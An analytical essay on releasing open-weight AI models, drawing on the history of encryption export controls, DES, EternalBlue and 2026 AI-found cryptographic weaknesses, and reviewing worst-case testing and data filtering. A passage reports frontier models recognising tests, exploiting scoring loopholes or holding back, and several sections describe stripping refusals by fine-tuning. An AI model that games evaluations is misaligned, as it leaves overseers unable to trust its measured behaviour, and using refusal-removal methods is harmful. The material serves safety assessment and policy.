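The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's communications, was uneasy about the new research. In 1977 one of its employees, apparently acting alone, warned an engineering society that presenting such work at international meetings might break arms-export law. The researchers went ahead. By the early 1980s the NSA had settled for a voluntary scheme in which academics could send it papers before publication.

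In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Friends put it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. US law treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, so customs officials opened a criminal investigation in 1993. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without bringing charges. Even a conviction could not have retrieved the copies already distributed. By then MIT Press had also printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules didn't cover books.

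Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, asked the State Department for permission before publishing a short encryption program. The department told him he would need an export licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for a right to publish model weights than its fame suggests. The appeal judges also relied on the fact that programmers read source code to follow each other's ideas, which nobody does with weights.

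The controls were failing commercially too. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by such a key in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a single review, and programmers to post open-source encryption online if they notified officials.

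### What officials feared

Officials feared that criminals and terrorists would plan their crimes in messages the police couldn't read. Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 1997 that this would devastate law enforcement unless the police had a way to read them. For years, encryption rarely stopped the police. In 2000 American police reported meeting encryption in 22 wiretaps, and they got the text in all of them. They first reported being unable to read intercepted messages in 2012, in four cases. By 2019 there were hundreds of such cases a year, so the problem Freeh predicted did develop, but more slowly than he expected.

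The benefits came sooner. Online banking and shopping depend on encryption, and software makers use it to show that updates really come from them. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that wider use would do more good than harm. Mike McConnell, who ran the NSA when it was promoting a chip that would have given the government access to encrypted calls, argued in 2015 that strong encryption everywhere served the public better than such access. Nobody can count the crimes encryption has hidden, but few people would now give it up to solve them.

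Export restrictions also did lasting damage. Software written in the 1990s to comply with them supported weak keys. In 2015, fifteen years after the restrictions ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted these keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

### A defence built in before disclosure

Governments and companies had more success when they kept an attack secret while building a defence. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for civilian use. DES scrambles each block of text in 16 rounds. In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers published a new way to attack such ciphers. The attacker has the target encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then uses statistical patterns in how the differences pass through the rounds to find the key.

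In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could also break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. The full 16-round version resisted the attack unusually well. Their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, reports that just before it went to press, Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, told them that IBM had known about the technique in 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith calculated that the attack would need more than 10^15 bytes of text chosen by the attacker, or about a thousand terabytes.

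The NSA had asked IBM to keep the technique secret, according to an encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library. Coppersmith said this was because the technique worked against many other ciphers and publishing it might harm national security. It stayed secret for about 16 years. The government adopted DES in 1977, so its users were protected from the attack about 13 years before the public learned of it.

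People who designed other ciphers in those years didn't know what to guard against. The new technique easily broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher of the 1980s. The secrecy also made outsiders suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES, because IBM could not explain its design choices. DES's designers could prepare only for attacks they knew about, and in 1993 a Japanese cryptographer published a different one that worked somewhat better against DES. The cipher's simplest weakness, its short 56-bit key, had always been public. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days by trying them in turn.

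### A fix that people did not install

DES had its defence from its first day of use, whereas a fix for software already in use has to reach every machine. The NSA had found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and reportedly used an exploit for it, called EternalBlue, for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Then somebody stole the exploit. Microsoft issued a fix on March 14, 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14.

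On May 12 attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer by itself, locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, and their owners had not installed the fix, which had been available to them for 59 days. Users of the older Windows XP got a free fix only after the attack began.

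Even after WannaCry, not everyone updated. In late June another attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit and did billions of dollars in damage. It could also spread with stolen passwords, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

A developer that delays a release to help defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, should therefore count how many systems have installed the fixes, not just how many flaws people have found. The NSA's experience also shows the risk of keeping a flaw secret for years. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, the fix would have been years old when the exploit leaked, and far fewer machines would have lacked it.

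### The discoveries of 2026

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer and more efficient method, protect much of the internet. A large enough quantum computer could break both. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

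In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum standard. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the company told governments, industry partners and HAWK's developers before publishing. The weakness affected no system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). This is about the best time to find a flaw, because nobody has to replace anything yet.

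Anthropic's next results concerned the lattices behind the standards. Anthropic showed the results to outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30 with the panel's verdict, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. For a fixed number of structured blocks, the work required grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each block. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so the attack's advantage barely applies to them. The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even their weakest versions.

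The panel expects the attack to improve, but it recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because breaking the old systems takes far fewer quantum resources. It also suggested combining methods based on different mathematics and building systems in which one method is easy to replace. On December 3 NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. Open publication did little harm here, because the attack is far from practical and other researchers can now look for its limits.

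A different set of discoveries is still secret. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum systems. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had reported them to the government and would not publish their methods.

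The secrecy hides how the attack works better than it hides what the attack breaks. On the day the NSA's advisory came out, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the advisory's list of approved and disapproved methods that 256-bit elliptic curves, among the most widely used, were probably broken or much weaker than expected. An attacker can make the same inference and now knows to look for a weakness in those curves. In 2005, the NSA had urged people to switch from RSA to elliptic curves, according to SMBlog.

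Defenders have less information than they need. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST has named no affected algorithms and fears that a rushed upgrade will take important systems down. But officials could hardly urge everyone to replace their encryption without giving a reason, and publishing the attack would have helped spies before most organisations could respond. Announcing the danger while withholding the method seems a reasonable compromise, provided people use the time to respond.

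It isn't clear that they will have enough. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. Britain's deadline for the most important systems is the end of 2030, and Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the country's cyber agency has not brought it forward. The agency's technology chief may be too optimistic in expecting that criminals won't be able to use the discovery. Nobody has measured how far behind open-weight models are in finding new mathematics, but even a three-year lag would make the capability publicly available before Britain's deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with such attacks, but these don't affect models that others have published.

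Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI work on cryptography at the NSA's request, and the agency may require researchers to hold security clearances and show it important findings first, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Reuters says these could be the strictest US restrictions on cryptography since the failed controls of the 1990s. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. GCHQ's four-year lead supports her warning, although IBM and the NSA kept their lead for 16 years. AI will probably make such leads shorter.

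### Harvest now, decrypt later

Someone who can't read an encrypted message today can record it and wait for a way to break the encryption. Security people call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA says adversaries are already doing it. Once the encryption can be broken, years of recorded messages become readable. Switching to stronger encryption protects new messages but not those already recorded.

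The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. If

*x* + *y* > *z*

then some information will become readable while it still matters. For a medical record that should stay private for 20 years, in a hospital that needs four years to switch, the present encryption has to last at least 24 years. SMBlog notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while few people will care who can read their shopping history by then.

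Digital signatures prove who sent something, and an organisation that replaces them before the attack becomes possible is mostly safe. A forger who learns to fake a signature in 2035 can't go back and log in to a bank account in 2026. However, a secret that somebody recorded before the switch stays exposed.

Published weights have a similar problem. Someone can download a model, fail to get past its protections and keep the file until a better technique appears. The developer would have to judge those protections against methods nobody has invented yet. This matters more for biology, where a dangerous method can keep working for decades, than for hacking, since an old model's knowledge of software goes out of date.

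### How far weights resemble encryption

Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, as soon as they install it. PGP can hide a criminal's messages, but it can't break into anyone's computer. A general AI model can help a company find flaws in its own software and help an attacker exploit the same flaws. The attacker can act at once, while the company has to write a fix and get its customers to install it. For a model like GLM-5.3, EternalBlue is at least as relevant a precedent as PGP.

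Encryption can also be used to do harm. The WannaCry ransomware used RSA and other methods to lock its victims' files so that only the attackers could unlock them. Two researchers had described this kind of extortion in 1996, but the public debate at the time was about wiretaps, and ransomware became a major industry only in the 2010s. If people misjudged how criminals would use a technology as narrow as encryption, they are likely to miss more of the ways criminals will use a general-purpose AI model.

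The failure of the export controls is also limited evidence about weights. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, so the US government was trying to control something that people everywhere could make themselves. Rebuilding a frontier model that way takes a great deal of money and computing power, so it is more realistic to delay the release of weights. A model's discoveries are much easier to pass on. An attack on elliptic curves might fit in a few pages, and anyone who learned it could use it without access to the model that found it.

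## What has to be tested before release?

The developer of a hosted model can test the version customers will use, with refusals, filters and monitoring in place. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend the stricter standard of measuring how dangerous a well-resourced user could make the model by changing it.

Testing a model as released and testing it after further training can give very different results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI uses, with detailed questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20 percent. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero as released because it refused to answer, but it scored higher than the experts after OpenAI trained it further.

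Many published safety results concern only the model as released. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist cleverly worded prompts better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but added that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. The finding is much more useful to a company choosing a model for customer service than to someone worried about a determined attacker.

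*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models have larger gaps. If so, testing only the version with safeguards becomes more misleading as models grow.

The developer of a hosted model also needs to know what the model could do without safeguards, since users sometimes get past them and thieves might steal the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the American closed models it used for comparison with their outer safeguards switched off. But a host can take its safeguards into account when deciding whether to offer the model, because it can repair them if they fail.

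### How worst-case testing works

Worst-case testing means removing a model's safeguards, training it to strengthen its dangerous skills, and then measuring what it can do. Casper and colleagues reviewed the field in March 2026 and knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this kind of training before release. No standard procedure exists, so OpenAI's study is the best guide to how to do this testing.

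Testers first decide what kind of attacker to imitate, because a government laboratory could do very different things with the same weights than a student with a laptop could. OpenAI imagined a team with strong technical skills, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Zhang complains that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, and wants them to write down the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing begins, much as medical researchers register the design of a trial.

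The next step is to remove the model's refusals. OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

Removing a model's refusals lets testers see what it already knows, but an attacker might also teach it more. OpenAI therefore trained gpt-oss on a mixture of biology problems, with extra practice in finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, its weakest skill in early experiments. For hacking, OpenAI used 264 challenges from security competitions.

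The model also gets tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser and a command line. Because it could use these to look up answers online, OpenAI blocked the websites that contained solutions to the hacking challenges.

Test results depend on how much information the model gets and how many attempts it is allowed. Noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article from an Italian technology company, gives figures for CyberGym, a test in which a model has to trigger known software flaws. The same model with the same software succeeded 3.45 percent of the time when it got the least information about the flaw and 17.12 percent when it got the most. The number of attempts matters because a real attacker can keep trying. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make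 that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

Finally, the testers compare the model with human experts and with models people can already get. The second comparison measures marginal risk, the risk that the release would add. Ideally every model would go through the same training, but OpenAI did not have the capacity to train its rivals' models this way. It therefore compared a specially trained gpt-oss with ordinary versions of the others, which probably exaggerated the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

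### What OpenAI found

The extra training helped a lot in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. But the trained version did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on three of four biology tests, and beat it by only one point on the fourth. It couldn't match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

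The training did very little to improve hacking ability. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

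These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Its reasoning depended heavily on o3, which it had placed below "High" risk. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. But METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for "High" in advance, but did not say what they were. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but they can't check how close o3 came to the "High" thresholds.

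METR's review shows why it helps to involve outsiders before the weights are public. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. One led OpenAI to add the practice in finding laboratory mistakes, which made the safety test harder to pass. But METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

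### The assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published the open-weight model Inkling on July 15, 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), it announced the smaller Inkling-Small at the same time but held back that model's weights until it had tested them. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists July 30 as the release date.

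Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a broader assessment than OpenAI's. The company's own tests covered three areas:

- knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the ability to apply it in realistic settings
- other kinds of misuse, including harmful actions the model might take through tools
- harmful requests in text, images and audio, mixed with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages

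Four outside organisations also got early access. Scale AI tried to make the model break the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tested the model's weapons and hacking skills. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and checked whether the model could tell when it was being tested.

Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions did about as well as existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

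This appears to have been a less demanding worst-case test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, but not training them in the dangerous fields. The results are therefore better evidence of what an ordinary user could do with an "uncensored" copy than of what a skilled team could. Thinking Machines also published no scores for these versions, and the programmer Simon Willison remarked that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs.

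The conclusion is plausible anyway, because people could already download stronger models. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 63.8 percent for Inkling and 82.7 percent for GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. A developer whose model is the strongest available couldn't argue this way, and Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

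### What others can add after release

Before release, OpenAI and Thinking Machines measured what they could get their models to do, but other people keep working with the weights afterwards, with more time and newer methods. The best evidence of how much this later work can add comes from Z.ai, which published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later.

According to Z.ai's download page for GLM-5.3, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement comes from post-training. A base model comes from the first, long stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Z.ai trained GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, on 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at this stage, according to its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

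| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, command-line work | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| CyberGym, triggering known flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench, building exploits for Chrome's V8 | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in two hours | 29 | 105 |

Outside results support the trend. AISI and CAISI also measured GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench, and both CAISI and Anthropic found GLM-5.3 far better at hacking than earlier open models. The business news site KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects.

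Only Z.ai has said that the two models share a base. Both have about 753 billion weights, which fits the claim but doesn't prove it. Both files are public, so researchers could check the claim. Casper and colleagues mention statistical methods for determining whether two models were trained independently.

GLM-5.2 had been public since June, and if the claim is right, its base could support much of the hacking skill that worried people in August. Testing the model as released would not have revealed this, and even a worst-case test like OpenAI's might have missed most of it. Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change in gpt-oss's general abilities because it had already been trained extensively, and they found that extra hacking training did little for a model that was bad at long tasks. But Z.ai made its model much better at long tasks, and hacking skill "developed faster than we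 expected", according to the model's download page.

Z.ai calls the hacking skill "emergent", while Axios reports that the company trained the model specifically for security work. Both may be partly true. But if the skill came even partly from general programming training, a company that only wants a better coding assistant could make a public model more dangerous without meaning to. Testers who train a model only on hacking would then underestimate how dangerous it could become.

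Not everyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 could have produced GLM-5.3. eWeek attributes the gains to more reinforcement learning and to artificial practice environments, which take skill and computing power to build and use. Z.ai also had its own data and the engineers who had made the earlier model. It may have started from the base model, whereas outsiders had the finished GLM-5.2 to work with. The gain shows how much a capable developer can add, but most people who download a model could add far less.

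Companies as capable as Z.ai usually have their own base models, so a public one matters most to teams that can afford a large round of post-training but can't train a frontier model from scratch. That is roughly the attacker OpenAI imagined. Whether such a team could have matched Z.ai depends on what the work cost. The budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker would cover a few million dollars but not tens of millions.

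However, it only takes one capable team to do the work and publish the result. METR noted that OpenAI's study left out this possibility, and gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively and then releases the weights. Z.ai did much the same with its own model, GLM-5.3. Once it was published, people who could never have done the training could download it.

### Can any test set a limit?

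No test before release can establish the limit of what people will eventually do with a model. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic admitted that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

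A worst-case test shows only how far a team with certain skills and a certain budget got, using the methods available at the time. It is still useful because if testers can make a model dangerous in two weeks, attackers probably can too, and the developer finds out while it can still keep the weights private. A reassuring result needs a margin for later progress, and whoever sets the release threshold has to decide how large that margin should be.

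The developer may have better evidence about this margin than anyone else. If it is already training a successor from the same base, early versions show what further training can do. A large jump in their hacking skill would be a reason to test the older model again before publishing it.

Hard tests also give earlier warning than easy ones. GLM-5.2 already scored 81 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so that test could show little further improvement. It scored 4.6 percent on the newer version, where the improvement to 28.3 percent was obvious. But a score near zero shouldn't reassure anyone by itself, because a model that narrowly fails a task gets the same zero as one that isn't close.

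Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in how testers score them. If a model holds back, its score understates what it can do. Worst-case testing should reduce this problem because the training rewards success, though nobody can be sure that it has brought out every capability. A score can also be too high because the model found a loophole or remembered the answer. More training won't fix that, so testers have to check how the model reached its answers.

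A model's ability to recognise a test is a bigger problem for studies of what the model chooses to do, such as Apollo's tests of Inkling for sabotage, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass them. With open weights, even a correct result applies only until somebody fine-tunes the model to behave differently.

### When a test can still change the decision

A test before release is useful only if the developer can still act on the result. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models has developers run lighter tests at suitable points during development, complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market and monitor it afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model has fewer options at each stage.

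| Stage | Useful tests | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Trials of data filters on small models; estimates of the safety gap | Training data, model size, whether to train at all |
| During training | Short capability tests on unfinished versions | Remaining data and training, whether to continue |
| Before release | Full worst-case tests; outside review | Built-in safeguards, who gets access, whether to publish the weights |
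| After release | Tests of altered versions and new training methods | Society's defences and the developer's next model |

Early tests matter most for knowledge the developer wants to keep out of the model, because removing it after training is difficult. OpenAI cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half. It later compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability and no such cut, and found that the reduction had made no substantial difference to gpt-oss's biology skills. Casper and colleagues warn that a faulty filter may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, when fixing it could mean starting again. Trying the filter on a small model first would catch some mistakes with little computation, although a small model may lack the skills that make the large one dangerous.

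Slow tests, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, have to begin before the model is finished. A developer could run a slow test with an earlier model, then use quick tests to estimate how much more the new model would help.

Results also go out of date when the model changes. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the affected parts again after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. GLM-5.3 shows why retesting is needed even when the base model hasn't changed. Publicly releasing the weights of a hosted model also calls for new tests, even if the weights stay the same, because earlier results may have depended on safeguards that users could then remove.

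After a model's weights are published, other people modify it, often without the developer knowing. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible as a provider under the EU's AI Act, but only for its own modifications. This could lead an established company to test its version, but it is unlikely to have much effect on someone who uploads a modified model anonymously.

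Government testers can also get the weights too late. AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot began offering the model and four days before the date by which it had promised to publish the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to a few tests. AISI planned to run its usual hacking tests on the model once the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect that release. Tse and colleagues recommend audits with full access to a model's weights and internal workings. Moonshot could have allowed such an audit by giving the institutes the weights in confidence before publishing them.

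## Which protections survive release?

A developer whose model does badly in a worst-case test can still try to make it safer before publishing the weights, but the protections that are easiest to add at that point are also the easiest for users to remove. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a search for a method that would work after a test had revealed a dangerous capability, withstand deliberate attempts to bring the capability back, and preserve the model's other skills. In experiments with harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, such as recalling facts and running code, no method met all three requirements.

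Alternatively, a developer can act earlier by choosing what goes into the training data, training the model to resist tampering, training it to refuse harmful requests, and putting filters around the finished product. Developers usually take these steps in roughly that order, and the later ones are generally easier to undo.

Filters and refusals, which come last, are easy to remove. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, reports almost no guardrails in models after people have removed their refusals. Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used data can erode a model's safety training, so a clinic that adapts a model to write medical notes may end up with a less safe model without noticing.

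Rathi and Radford (2026) explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* why protections added late in training are so weak. The base model picks up capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training mainly makes them usable. A model trained to refuse a question may therefore still have the information needed to answer it.

The table compares the four protections. A step is one round of training, in which the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights change slightly.

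| Protection | When the developer adds it | How well it lasts once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving material out of the training data | Before the main training | In a small model, it withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining |
| Training to resist tampering | Usually after the main training | Dozens to several hundred steps |
| Refusal training | After the main training | Cheap to remove; ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it |
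| Filters around the model | When the product is ready | Users can simply switch them off |

### Leaving out dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned dangerous biology would be harder to misuse. The researchers, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford University, trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

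A language model listed key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology with possible military uses, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. More than 91 percent of the documents in the main stage of training passed. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. A gentler version sent the flagged documents from the final stage of training to a second program, trained to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology, which restored nearly half of them. The whole process took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

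O'Brien and colleagues measured the results with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons, chosen so that the answers were harmless. A model could score 46 percent on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

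The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models, using up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best protections added after training. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid those later protections, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

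The filtering did not appear to reduce general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, and they warn that losing so much harmless text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

Resisting 10,000 steps of retraining is less impressive than it sounds, because the retraining took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much, and that a different attack would probably have recovered more. They think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good training material. The research collection they used, along with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to put together. This obstacle would largely disappear if someone published a suitable collection, so as a precaution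 O'Brien and colleagues kept private the documents they had removed.

### Does filtering work in larger models?

Later experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 30 times less. The filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

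*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and restoring the lost ability took more resources in larger models.

However, these models were all smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford's largest had 1.8 billion weights and the largest protein model had 3 billion, about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The evidence from bigger models is less encouraging, since halving some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data made no substantial difference to its skills.

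Removing half may not have been enough. Casper and colleagues think how well filtering works depends on how developers do it, and complain that developers rarely publish how much they removed. It's also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Rathi and Radford's trend suggests they don't, but it compares filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size. A very large filtered model could know far less than its unfiltered counterpart and still know enough to be dangerous.

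The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists the choice of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that have full access to the weights. The institute helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, so its endorsement is not independent, but no protection added later has comparable results.

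### Information the user supplies

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models could use information supplied after training. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Someone who has the right document can therefore get a model's help with a subject that was filtered out of its training data.

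O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the document could just read it, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring for someone looking up a fact than for a long project, where a model might combine dozens of papers or work out why an experiment failed. Casper and colleagues expect a model with no background in a subject to search less effectively than one that knows it, just as human beginners search less effectively than experts, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

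Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the summaries. In this method, the developer trains the model, after its main training, to scramble its processing of a chosen topic. Circuit breaking and filtering worked well together until the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the summary. That combined attack defeated every protection they tried.

The same weakness is useful to a company that hosts its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train the model without dangerous material and then let only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, connect the model to a library of the missing documents.

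### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. It had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws was rising steadily during the later stages of training. It traced this to security material in the general text used in the middle of training and in the tasks the model practised in reinforcement learning. It removed this material from both and kept the general programming tasks. The company said it did not want to push the limits of hacking ability with an open release, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

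It then compared the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. A model got the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
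|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The new training added about 57 percentage points, and leaving out the security material removed fewer than 10 of them, about a sixth. The released model was still more than twice as successful as its predecessor.

These scores may understate the effect of the filtering. The unfiltered model solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, which left little room for a larger lead, and the filtered model failed twice as often, on 19 percent of tasks rather than 9.5. The gap might be wider on harder tasks. Moonshot also built the filtered model on Kimi K3, which had already been through the first stage of training without the filter, so any security knowledge from that stage was still there. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what a filter could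 achieve if used from the start, or how easily someone could restore the missing skill.

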